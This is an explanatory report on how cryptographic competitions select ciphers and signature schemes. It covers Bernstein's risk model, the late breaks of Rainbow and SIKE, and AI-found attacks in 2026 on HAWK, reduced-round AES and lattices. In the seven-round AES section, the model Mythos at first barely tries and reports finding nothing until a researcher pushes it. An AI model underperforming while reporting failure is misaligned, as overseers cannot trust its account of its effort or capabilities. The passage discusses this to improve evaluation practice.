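The committee selected six ciphers for three kinds of use. Bernstein reports that nothing had publicly gone wrong with any of them in the following 59 months, but he doesn't take this as a guarantee. Cryptanalysts have broken other versions of OCB, one of the six, but not the exact version that CAESAR examined. Another of the six, Ascon, later won NIST's competition for lightweight encryption in 2023, so it has spent a total of about nine years under attack in competitions.

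### Seven competitions compared

Bernstein compiled the figures in the table. The numbers in brackets are months since the submission deadline. The post-quantum row, for schemes meant to resist quantum computers, shows the position in January 2024, when that competition was still running.

| Competition | What it sought | Years | Designs remaining (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Cipher | 1974–1976 | 1 → 1 selected (26) |
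| AES | Cipher | 1998–2000 | 15 → 5 (14) → 1 selected (28) |
| eSTREAM | Stream ciphers | 2005–2008 | 34 → 27 (11) → 16 (24) → 8 selected (36) |
| SHA-3 | Hash function | 2008–2012 | 51 → 14 (9) → 5 (26) → 1 selected (48) |
| CAESAR | Authenticated ciphers | 2014–2019 | 56 → 29 (16) → 15 (29) → 7 (48) → 6 selected (59) |
| NIST post-quantum | Encryption and signatures | 2017– | 69 → 26 (13) → 15 (31) → 4 selected, 4 still under study (55) |
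| NIST lightweight | Encryption for small devices | 2019–2023 | 56 → 32 (6) → 10 (25) → 1 selected (48) |

Every competition after AES gave the public at least three years to attack the designs. Each also admitted at least twice as many designs as AES did, so cryptanalysts had more time but also more designs to study.

### Too few cryptanalysts

A limited number of experts are able and willing to attack ciphers in public, and they do it mostly to publish papers. A competition draws some of them away from other work, but it also creates designs that nobody would otherwise have proposed. Bernstein considers it "far from clear" that a submission gets more analysis per year than a proposal outside any competition.

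To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the same group of analysts worked on every competition and always divided its time equally among the remaining designs. In the first 14 months of the AES competition, each of the 15 candidates would have received 14/15 of a month of the group's time. Each of the five finalists would then have received another 14/5 months, for a total of about 3.7. CAESAR lasted more than twice as long, but each of its winners would have received only 3.6 months because there were so many other submissions. The figure is 5.8 months for SHA-3 and 1.6 for eSTREAM.

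Real analysts do not divide their time equally, and nobody knows how many worked on each competition, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a competition can clearly run twice as long without analysts spending any more time on the winners. SHA-3 does well in this calculation because NIST cut 51 designs to 14 within nine months and then left five finalists open to attack for almost two years. However, organisers make early cuts when they know least about the designs.

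Whether more analysts could make up for a shorter competition depends on why attacks take years to appear. Some attacks may need a long series of ideas that each build on the last, in which case only more time helps. Bernstein thinks a simpler explanation is that the few people capable of finding the attacks had not got round to looking. The attack on F-FCSR-H seems to fit his explanation, since it came from one observation about a core that had been public for years.

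### The chance that a survivor is breakable

Bernstein offers a simple model of the risk that remains after a competition. Let p(M) be the probability that somebody publicly breaks a scheme within M months of its publication. Five of the 15 AES candidates were broken within a year, which suggests that p(12) is about one third, though he wants far more data. As M grows, p(M) approaches a limit, p(∞), the probability that anyone ever breaks the scheme.

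Suppose an organiser waits 36 months and then picks a winner at random from the unbroken submissions. A share p(36) of all submissions is already out. A share p(∞) − p(36) is breakable, but nobody has published the attack yet, and the remaining 1 − p(∞) is secure. The organiser cannot tell the breakable survivors from the secure ones, so the probability of picking a breakable winner is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

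Bernstein imagines 1,000 proposals, of which cryptanalysts break 100 within 36 months and another 10 by month 180. At least 10 of the 900 proposals that survive the first 36 months are therefore breakable, so the risk of choosing a breakable one is at least about 1.1%. It may be higher, because cryptanalysts could break more of them after month 180. Cryptographers worry about a 2^-64 chance (one in 18 quintillion) that a user chooses a weak key, and Bernstein asks whether it makes sense to worry about that but not about a 1% chance that the whole cipher is breakable.

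His numbers are invented, and the real risk could be much higher or lower. One of the eight ciphers eSTREAM selected (12.5%) was broken within five months, but eight ciphers are too few for a reliable estimate.

The model also assumes that the public eventually finds every attack that a real attacker would find, which Bernstein calls optimistic. It assumes that competitions do not attract weaker designs than cryptographers propose elsewhere, and it treats each proposal's fate as independent of the others. The independence assumption matters most when an organiser picks several winners as insurance, because a single new method may defeat all the ciphers that share a structure. Cryptanalysts have broken many submissions to the most recent competitions too, which suggests that designers have not improved enough since the 1990s for the old data to exaggerate the risk.

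Nobody publicly broke the hash function MD5 until 2004, twelve years after its publication. A hash function computes a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same fingerprint. The 1992 publication conjectured that finding two such files would take 2^64 operations. Cryptanalysts had already warned before the break that their techniques would probably work against MD5. Researchers later used the weakness to forge the certificates by which browsers recognise websites.

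A competition that ended after 36 months, or even after ten years, would have counted MD5 as a survivor. But the flaw that became public in 2004 had been in the algorithm since 1992, and a well-funded attacker could have found it long before the public did. In 2012, analysts found that the Flame malware had been exploiting MD5 since at least 2010, using a variant of the attack that was new to the public. They thought Flame's makers might have developed this variant before researchers published their own version of the attack.

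Organisers tend to favour speed rather than choose at random among the survivors, so Bernstein extends the model by dividing proposals into a faster half and a slower half. If a third of fast designs are broken within 36 months and ten enter, the chance that all ten are broken is (1/3)^10, about one in 59,000. A fast design will almost certainly win, so the risk that the winner is later broken depends on how often fast designs are broken after 36 months.

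Suppose that in the example above, 50 of the 100 early breaks and 8 of the 10 late ones were of fast designs. Of the 500 fast designs, 450 survive the first 36 months and at least 8 of those are breakable, so the risk rises from 1.1% to 1.8%. This split is also made up, but it is plausible because a designer can often gain speed by doing less scrambling, which leaves less protection if attacks improve. Bernstein concedes that real data might show fast designs to be safer.

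### Ways to reduce the risk

Organisers can set narrower goals so that analysts have less to examine. Before CAESAR, cryptographers discussed a competition for complete secure sessions between computers, but they worried that it would require too much new analysis and settled for authenticated ciphers. However, a narrow goal can leave out something users need, and then the hard part gets no public testing.

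They can also pay more attention to expert warnings. An attack often begins when somebody notices that a design resembles a broken one, and turning that resemblance into an attack may take years and another person. Bernstein suggests tracking the lines of attack on each submission that experts consider unexplored.

The eSTREAM committee's warnings have a mixed record. The committee described the security margin of Grain v1, one of its eight choices, as "very tight", and in 2018 cryptanalysts published an attack on the full cipher that is faster than trying every key. It gave no such warning about F-FCSR-H. It mentioned that some people distrusted Trivium because it was so simple, but *The eSTREAM Portfolio in 2012* (Cid and Robshaw, 2012) reports that no such attack on the full cipher was known. If organisers eliminated every design that somebody found suspicious, rivals would have a reason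 to invent suspicions. Bernstein admits that he cannot prove that expert judgement works better than choosing the fastest unbroken cipher.

The most obvious remedy is a longer competition. Bernstein suggests extending it "until the attack picture has settled down", but it is hard to know when that has happened. Five more months would have kept eSTREAM from recommending F-FCSR-H, but the attack picture for that cipher had already seemed settled. Catching the break of MD5 would have taken 12 years, and two post-quantum schemes, Rainbow and SIKE, were broken only in the last rounds of NIST's competition.

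While people wait for a new cipher, they have to keep using the old one. When Cid and Robshaw reviewed the seven remaining eSTREAM ciphers almost four years after their selection, they were still not sure whether people should accept the ciphers or remain cautious.

Larger security margins help even against attacks nobody predicted. Sosemanuk, another eSTREAM cipher, has a claimed security level of 2^128. An attack from 2006 needed 2^224 operations, and in 2008 the committee called the margin "very considerable". By 2009 cryptanalysts needed only about 2^136 operations, so without that margin Sosemanuk would now be broken. Bernstein imagines a competition that requires every cipher to have twice as many rounds as it seems to need, and expects this would prevent most but not all breaks.

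A fast cipher can also have a large security margin, because users can run extra rounds in the time it saves. Bernstein estimates that his own cipher, Salsa20, reaches a security level of 2^128 with 8 rounds, at 54 operations per bit of message, and that Serpent needs 12 rounds and about 75 operations. A user limited to 80 operations per bit could therefore run 12 rounds of Salsa20, four more than it needs, but could not add even one round to Serpent's 12.

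Designers have little reason to offer wide security margins. They tend to be confident in their own work, and they saw NIST pass over Serpent for being slow. Bernstein recommended 20 rounds for Salsa20, but the eSTREAM committee chose the 12-round version as the best balance of speed and security. As of 2012, the best attack reached eight rounds, so the committee's choice had held up.

A margin also protects only against improvements in the kind of attack it measures, so it doesn't help against timing attacks like those on AES. Extra work does harm when it discourages people from using encryption at all. From 2015 Google required Android phones to encrypt their storage, but exempted those that ran AES too slowly. It closed that gap in 2019 with a faster method, which decrypted 112 megabytes per second on a common cheap chip, compared with 20 for AES. Bernstein, who generally wants larger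 margins, complains that SHA-3 had to resist one type of attack up to a "useless" level of 2^512 operations. This made it slower and delayed its adoption, which he counts as a security failure if people use something weaker instead.

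## Rainbow and SIKE: two schemes broken in the last rounds

The ciphers described so far only work if the sender and receiver already share a key. A browser and a website that have never been in contact can set one up with public-key cryptography, in which each party keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Digital signatures use the same idea. The owner of a secret key signs a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Both uses are secure only if nobody can work out the secret key from the public one. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the secret keys for RSA and the other systems the internet has long relied on, so in 2016 NIST asked for replacements that would resist such an attack.

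NIST accepted 69 submissions in 2017 and cut the list to 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. Seven of the 15 were finalists, from which NIST expected to choose its first standards, and the other eight were alternates that it might standardize later. On 5 July 2022, NIST selected Kyber for encryption and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures, and kept four more schemes for a fourth round.

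Five months before that announcement, Ward Beullens of IBM broke Rainbow, one of the finalists. Less than four weeks after it, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Catholic University of Leuven broke SIKE, one of the four schemes NIST had just kept.

### Rainbow

A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations in many unknowns. To sign a message, the signer finds values for the unknowns that make the equations give a result computed from the message. Solving such a system is normally very hard, but the signer has built the equations around a hidden structure that makes it easy. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed Rainbow in 2005 as a two-layer version of the older Oil and Vinegar scheme.

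Cryptanalysts developed at least five kinds of attack on Rainbow and its predecessors in the early 2000s. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) reports that the subject seemed settled after 2008, until the competition gave people a reason to return to it. During the second round, one group greatly improved an old attack, but not enough to threaten Rainbow. Two other researchers showed that a different attack worked better than anyone had assumed, and the Rainbow team responded by slightly enlarging its parameters (the numbers that set the size of the equations). In the third round, Beullens published new attacks that cut the security of the smallest version by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

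The Rainbow team replied that its parameters still met NIST's requirements. NIST wanted every scheme to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which it put at 2^143 elementary operations, and the estimate for Beullens's attack was 2^127. But NIST never defined which operations to count, an omission Bernstein (2023) criticizes in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*. The total can change a lot depending on whether one counts memory access, so the team could defend its claim despite the lower estimate.

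Beullens ended the argument in February 2022 by breaking the smallest second-round version of Rainbow on a laptop. Rainbow's secret key includes a hidden set of vectors (lists of numbers) for which every equation in the public key comes out as zero, and an attacker who finds one of them can remove the scheme's outer layer. In this version, that meant solving 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns. Beullens noticed that after picking a vector at random, he could write down 64 further linear equations that one of the hidden vectors would also satisfy about one time in 15. He used these to reduce the number of unknowns to 31. The laptop then needed 3 hours and 32 minutes to test each random vector, so the attack took 53 hours on average. An older attack broke the remaining layer.

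The parameters in the final round were slightly larger, and Beullens estimated that breaking them would take 2^8 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop or a weekend on 256 laptops. The attack weakened the two larger versions of Rainbow by another factor of about 2^20 each, but breaking them remained far from practical. NIST dropped Rainbow. The designers could have switched to larger parameters, but IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* explains that Rainbow would then have been less efficient than plain Oil and Vinegar, which is simpler and better understood.

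### SIKE

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a shared key, based on SIDH, an idea that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. It was the most compact scheme in the competition, but roughly ten times slower than many of its rivals.

SIKE uses an enormous network in which every point is an elliptic curve and lines connect curves that are related in a particular way. Alice and Bob start at the same curve. Each takes a secret random walk through the network and publishes the curve where it ends. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint, so that both arrive at the same curve, which gives them their shared key. An eavesdropper can see where the first walks start and end, but not the routes.

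To make the second walk possible, Alice and Bob must also publish where their first walks sent certain points of the starting curve. An eavesdropper therefore learns more than the two ends of each route. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, notes that these extra points had "always been a concern".

For ten years nobody managed to use them against the versions of SIDH that mattered. In June 2021 Craig Costello, a member of the SIKE team at Microsoft Research, gave a talk at NIST's conference to mark SIDH's tenth anniversary. The accompanying paper, *The Case for SIKE*, opens with a section called "A decade unscathed". Costello showed that RSA and several other famous systems had all lost security in their first ten years. SIKE's estimated security had risen, because later analysts found that the best attack needed more computing resources than the designers had thought,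 and the team had reduced its key sizes as a result. He answered critics who called SIKE too new by arguing that the age of a problem matters less than how long people have failed to improve the best attack on it.

According to Quanta Magazine, Decru was trying to extend SIDH when it occurred to him that his approach might break it. He and Castryck searched the literature and found an unrelated theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. They then worked out the attack in one or two days.

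Kani's theorem concerns surfaces built from pairs of elliptic curves. The attacker guesses the first step of a secret walk and uses the published points to start another walk, from surface to surface. If the guess is right, the theorem guarantees that this walk ends at a surface that splits back into two curves. Hardly any surfaces do, so a wrong guess almost never leads to one. The attacker can therefore confirm each step of the secret walk before guessing the next. In the smallest version of SIKE, one of the two secret walks has 137 steps with three choices at each, so there are about 2 × 10^65 possible routes. Checking one step at a time takes only a few hundred tests.

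Castryck and Decru's program broke the smallest version of SIKE in 62 minutes on a single processor core, according to *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), the post that alerted NIST's mailing list. The three larger versions took about 2, 8 and 20 hours. Within weeks, someone had reduced the time for the smallest to ten minutes. By 2023, two researchers, one of them Decru, could recover a key for the largest version in 11 seconds, although its designers had aimed for a security level of 2^256.

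A wider security margin would not have helped SIKE. Going from its smallest parameters to its largest made the original attack only about 20 times slower, whereas the larger versions of Rainbow are still impractical to attack. Castryck and Decru broke only the special case that SIKE used, and the general problem of finding a route between two curves without the extra points remains unsolved.

### The warnings about SIKE

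Cryptanalysts had been attacking the extra points for years. In 2016 Steven Galbraith and three colleagues showed that a dishonest partner could gradually recover the other side's reused key by sending manipulated points. SIKE included a standard conversion that prevents this. Christophe Petit then found that the points can reveal the secret if one party's walk is much longer than the other's, and several groups improved his method. These attacks did not apply to SIKE because its two walks were about equally long.

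Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny tried to bridge that gap. They described a range of failed attempts, including one to adapt Petit's attack, and concluded that it seemed "extremely unlikely" to work on the balanced walks that SIDH really used. Costello cited their paper as evidence that clever people had tried and failed. In 2022 Martindale and Luciano Maino found an attack on those same balanced walks, independently of Castryck and Decru. (Maino had been working with the other two on a loosely related project, as *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* acknowledges, so the discoveries may not have been entirely separate.)

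Others had no attack on SIKE but were uneasy about it. Bernstein wrote in 2020 that SIKE was one of only three second-round submissions that had lost no security during the competition, but that it "scares me for being too new". A year later he replied to Costello that progress on attacks using the extra points had "killed a huge part of the SIKE parameter space". Daniel Apon of NIST called SIKE a fantastic scheme, but said its underlying problem was relatively new and asked, "Who knows here?"

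None of this removed SIKE from the competition, because no published attack worked against the parameters used there. Costello also wrote that if the attacks got close, Alice could hide the structure of the starting curve by first walking to a new one. The attack that broke SIKE left no time for repairs, and within weeks more general attacks made it unlikely that anyone could save the scheme.

NIST kept SIKE as an alternate and postponed the decision instead of eliminating it on suspicion. Suspicion has a poor record as a criterion for eliminating schemes. People also distrusted Trivium during eSTREAM, and it held up. In a news article reposted by StatNano (2022), Galbraith says that concerns about SIKE were one reason NIST had not selected it, and that they turned out to be right. Bernstein points out, however, that NIST called SIKE "an attractive candidate for standardization" in its July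 2022 report.

### Did the competition work?

Both breaks arguably show that the competition worked. Schneier, in *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition*, compares NIST's contests to demolition derbies, in which everyone spends a few years attacking everyone else's designs and some are supposed to break. NIST standardized neither Rainbow nor SIKE, so nobody had to replace them in millions of products. Jao, who helped invent SIDH, was disappointed but told Quanta Magazine that "at least it got broken now".

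NIST was arguably lucky with the timing. Counting from the submission deadline, the attack on Rainbow came in month 50 and the one on SIKE in month 55. AES, eSTREAM, SHA-3 and the lightweight competition had all ended by month 48. If NIST had kept to any of those schedules, both schemes would have been unbroken when it made its choice.

NIST might well have chosen Rainbow, which was one of three finalists for signatures, since it selected the other two. But an attack found during the third round had already reduced Rainbow's security by a factor of a million, and NIST might have passed over it for that reason alone. SIKE was further from becoming a standard, but Cloudflare and Google had already used it in a large-scale experiment. A late break is also worse for encryption than for signatures, because an attacker can store encrypted messages for years and read them once somebody finds the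 attack.

The view that the process worked fits Rainbow better than SIKE. Cryptanalysts had mostly left Rainbow alone for a decade, the competition brought them back, and their attacks improved in steps until one succeeded. Anyone following the literature in 2021 had good reason to doubt Rainbow. The attacks on SIKE did not follow this pattern. In the StatNano article, the cryptographer Chris Peikert says that serious attacks usually come early, build up over time or only weaken a system, and that "in this instance we saw none of that".

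Finding the attack on SIKE also depended heavily on chance. The theorem had been in print for 14 years when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH, so someone could have found the attack in 2012, or it could still be unknown today. Kristin Lauter helped develop this branch of cryptography and had also worked on the surfaces involved, and she told Quanta Magazine "shame on me" for not thinking of it. If an expert in both subjects missed the connection for years, a few more rounds of review would not reliably have found it.

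This undermines Costello's argument that a long period without progress should inspire confidence. Such a period could mean the problem is hard, or that few people have approached it from a useful direction. His own paper gives some reason to think the second explanation applied to SIKE. He guessed that orders of magnitude more people could sketch the idea behind the leading rival schemes than could explain the problem behind SIKE, and he thought this hindered its adoption more than its age did.

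### Evidence from the other submissions

Two dramatic cases can't show how well a selection process works, so Bernstein tallied the outcomes of all 69 original submissions as of November 2023. He called a scheme broken if somebody had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to attack than AES with a 128-bit key. If it was unclear how much computation an attack needed, he didn't count the scheme as broken. NIST's second-round list contained 28 of the original submissions, some of them merged, plus two redesigned schemes that he left out of his tally.

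| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Not broken during the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Of those 48, selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of those 48, not selected | 20 | 2 (10%) |

At least a quarter of the schemes that survived more than a year of public attack were therefore breakable. That is far above the 1% risk in the hypothetical example Bernstein had used to illustrate his earlier model, and it makes the breaks of Rainbow and SIKE look less unusual.

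More surprisingly, the schemes NIST picked did worse than the ones it rejected. Bernstein calculates that a random choice of 28 of the 48 schemes would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly. He suspects that NIST favoured fast schemes and that fast schemes tend to be weaker. But he also suggests that cryptanalysts may have paid more attention to the schemes NIST had selected. In that case, the rejected schemes may be just as weak, and the high failure rate among the selected ones would suggest that the competition was directing attackers to the right schemes.

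The comparison is also weaker evidence than the 1% suggests. A simpler test gives about 4% as the chance that 28 schemes drawn at random would include at least ten of the 12 that were broken. Both calculations treat the breaks as independent, and Bernstein himself warns that they were not. One line of attack broke four of the ten selected schemes that failed, and another two were related schemes that merged and were broken together. Counting each of these families as a single scheme leaves 6 breaks out of 24 among the selected and 2 out of 20 among the rejected. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Bernstein, who had entries of his own in the competition and has long criticised NIST's handling of it, has shown that the failure rate was high, but not that NIST chose badly.

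NIST's internal documents from late 2021 could show whether it was about to select Rainbow, which would mean the competition came within months of a serious mistake, or had already decided against it, in which case its judgement deserves more credit. Bernstein has obtained some records through a freedom of information case, but by 2023 they covered only small parts of the process. A record of how many hours experts spent on each scheme would help to separate his two explanations. If attention made the difference, equal effort on the rejected schemes should turn up about as many breaks.

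The winners' own record against attack will matter most, and it takes years to build. By November 2023 nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but NIST had selected them only 16 months earlier. Three of them, Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon, rely on related problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had improved the attacks on those problems every year since 2018.

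## HAWK: a competition candidate broken with an AI system

HAWK was an entry in NIST's 2022 call for more signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. According to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), it advanced to the third round on 14 May 2026 with eight other schemes, after 18 months of evaluation. In June the AI company Anthropic told HAWK's designers that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and HAWK was out of the competition the next day.

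### The attack

HAWK, like most of NIST's earlier winners, relies on lattices. Its lattice is the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates in hundreds of dimensions, which is easy to work with. The signer disguises this grid with a secret rotation and publishes a description of the result from which the rotation is hard to recover. Only someone who can undo the rotation can sign messages.

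A lattice also has symmetries, which are transformations that map the whole grid onto itself. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but they did not know whether this was possible. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos found such a symmetry. An attacker can use it to recover a key for HAWK-512, one of the two full-size versions, by finding the shortest vector in a 257-dimensional lattice. The difficulty of this search grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a smaller lattice greatly reduces the work.

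The table's estimates for HAWK-256 are Anthropic's. Those for the full-size versions come from *Beyond LWE* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind post-quantum schemes.

| Version | Work before the attack | Work after it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 2^26, about 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^42, about 4.4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^106, about 8 × 10^31 |

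HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers offered cryptanalysts as a practice target. A 67-million-fold speedup cuts a 7,600-year job to about an hour, and the attack recovers HAWK-256 keys within hours on a single server. Breaking the full-size versions is still infeasible. A machine performing a trillion operations per second would need about ten trillion years to break HAWK-512.

It is still a serious break. NIST had set the minimum in its main post-quantum competition at about 2^143 operations, and HAWK-512 fell from slightly above that minimum to a factor of 2^35 below it. Rainbow's designers could dispute how to count operations when their scheme seemed to miss the minimum by a factor of 2^16, but HAWK-512's larger gap leaves much less room for argument.

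### The withdrawal

HAWK's designers could have enlarged the keys, but Anthropic estimates that restoring the original security would have required doubling their size. According to a newsletter by the company qtonicquantum, the HAWK team concluded on NIST's public forum that larger keys, or a switch to a more complicated kind of lattice, would make the scheme uncompetitive. HAWK's selling point was its small size. One participant in the discussion observed that a HAWK-1024 public key and signature together took up about as much space as those of ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the standard that NIST had already made from Dilithium.

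*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 29 July, and the scheme's website, Hawk, confirms it. The designers had known about the attack since June, so they had weeks to consider it before withdrawing. Anthropic had also released code that carries out the attack on HAWK-256, and anyone on the forum could run it to check whether it recovered a key.

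Other people also found problems with HAWK. In the same forum thread, a researcher disclosed a mathematically different attack that they had developed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted the designers' claim that the scheme had certain extra protections. Some of these must hold even when an attacker registers a specially made public key, but HAWK's verification program hardly checks the keys it receives. The three separate findings suggest that two rounds of public review had left a good deal of HAWK unexamined.

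### Sixty hours of machine work

Mythos took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, and the computing cost about $100,000. One Anthropic researcher supervised the work over a week. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mainly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking.

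Several copies of the model worked in parallel. Two of them looked into the decisive idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other found a way to make it work. Human cryptanalysts can also be too pessimistic, as Martindale was about attacking SIKE before helping to break it. But it is much easier to have a second copy of a model reconsider an idea than to find a second expert who can spend a year on it.

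The attack also fits Bernstein's view that many breaks remain unfound only because nobody capable has looked for them. The literature already described the kind of symmetry to look for. Mythos reviewed that literature, tried many ideas and ran experiments, and did so more thoroughly than anybody had in two years of public review.

### Seven-round AES and the time spent checking

Anthropic published a second attack on the same day, against a version of AES-128 with seven of its ten rounds. The attacker can choose messages and see how they are encrypted under an unknown key. The best earlier attack of this type built a huge table in advance, and at one stage the attacker had to look up each of 256 possible values of an unknown quantity. Mythos devised a lookup method that gives the same answer for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. Each lookup takes more computation,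 but Mythos also found other savings, and the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack is impractical because it needs 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years to encrypt at a trillion per second. It also doesn't extend to an eighth round, so AES-128 still has the three-round margin that Mouha reported in 2021.

At first Mythos made no serious attempt to find an attack, and reported that it had found nothing because AES was the most studied cipher of its kind. The researcher sent a few short messages telling it to look for new ideas instead of easy ones and not to switch to another cipher. Several days later it produced the main idea, and after about a week and a billion tokens (word fragments) of output it had produced the finished attack.

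If the researcher had accepted the first answer, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that a very capable model had attacked AES and failed, even though the model had barely tried. A failed attack by an AI system is therefore hard to interpret without a record of how long the system worked, what it tried and how its operators instructed it.

Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. They were not cryptographers and spent several hundred hours learning enough to check it and write the paper. Specialists would have been quicker, but when nobody can run an attack, somebody always has to check the argument. The HAWK attack was easier to check because running it shows whether it produces the key.

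Anthropic then tested Mythos on other ciphers. For LEA, an internationally standardized cipher for low-power devices, Mythos found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best previously published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^86 operations. Mythos also found a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds. Against Salsa20 and two hash functions, its improvements were less than tenfold. None of these results threatens a full cipher, which somewhat supports Bernstein's advice to include more rounds than seem necessary.

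Anthropic worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark of many ciphers that others can use to measure how well AI models break them. Anthropic plans to use it to track how the models' abilities change. The benchmark should also make failed attacks more informative, because a model that fails on one cipher but breaks many others has at least shown that it can do cryptanalysis.

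### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results by an unreleased research version of Claude. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours had been building for two weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA. Three of the papers support the security of lattice schemes. The fourth describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the problems behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the standard that NIST made from Kyber. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company.

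Anthropic had shown the results on 16 November to several outside cryptographers from a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, calls the attack "galactic", meaning that it is better in theory but needs far too much computation to use.

Both standards use lattices made of structured components of size n. If the number of components is fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and add components to reach higher security levels. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best older attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical.

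The HAWK attack ended the scheme's chances, though it was a smaller theoretical advance than the lattice attack because the work it requires still grows exponentially. The lattice attack changes the theory a great deal but has not so far affected the standards' practical security. CIRG expects somebody to improve it in the near future and considers it an open question whether such improvements will affect the standards. It recommends that NIST standardize more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. The current competition may help with this, since HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine third-round candidates.

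Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. CIRG counts this, together with the supporting theoretical results, as "meaningful evidence" for the security of the unstructured schemes. It urges AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they devoted to each. Bernstein lacked this information when he tried to explain why the schemes NIST had selected failed more often than the ones it had rejected.

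The panel had two weeks to examine four papers, and used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost. Anthropic published the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments step by step. Such checking could spare reviewers much of the work that the AES attack required, though they still have to work out what a correct theorem means for real systems.

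### The weaknesses that the companies are withholding

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not consider this an immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told the operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

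OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

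Neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms. NIST (2026) issued a short statement on 3 December reaffirming its confidence in the post-quantum standards and calling for an urgent reassessment of how long older systems will last. Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this left the public to piece together hints from social media, and asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him about a break of P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, but warned that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people.

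There is a reasonable case for keeping the details secret. Nobody used HAWK, so its designers could withdraw it, but billions of devices use the older public-key systems, which will take years to replace. Publishing a usable attack on them now would help criminals and foreign intelligence agencies before most users could protect themselves. The case gets weaker as more people become able to find the same attack. Two companies already have, and in their statement they endorse cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

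The government may do much more than ask for discretion. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. They also say the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do such sensitive work, and a right to see significant findings first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would continue the research.

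The public was in a similar position in the 1970s, when IBM's designers kept differential cryptanalysis secret. This time the public knows that a secret exists and which systems will replace the affected ones, so users can act on the warning without understanding it. But users cannot judge how urgent the warning is, and outside cryptographers cannot check whether related systems share the weakness.

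### Faster attacks and older evidence

AI systems could largely remove the shortage of analysts that limited the earlier competitions. A search the size of the HAWK attack on each of the 69 submissions to NIST's main post-quantum competition would have cost about $7 million at the same price per search. Most of these searches might have found nothing, and an organiser would want to repeat them with different models and instructions, but this is still a small sum compared with the cost of replacing a broken standard. The searches could also run at the same time. An organiser would no longer have to eliminate designs early just to save the experts' time.

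The experts would instead have to check the results. If a hundred AI systems each submit plausible attacks that take two people a month to check, a competition could run out of reviewers faster than before. Organisers can reduce the problem by requiring working code or a computer-checked proof where possible, though some important theoretical attacks will not fit either format. They can also ask designers to provide small practice versions of their designs, as HAWK's designers did.

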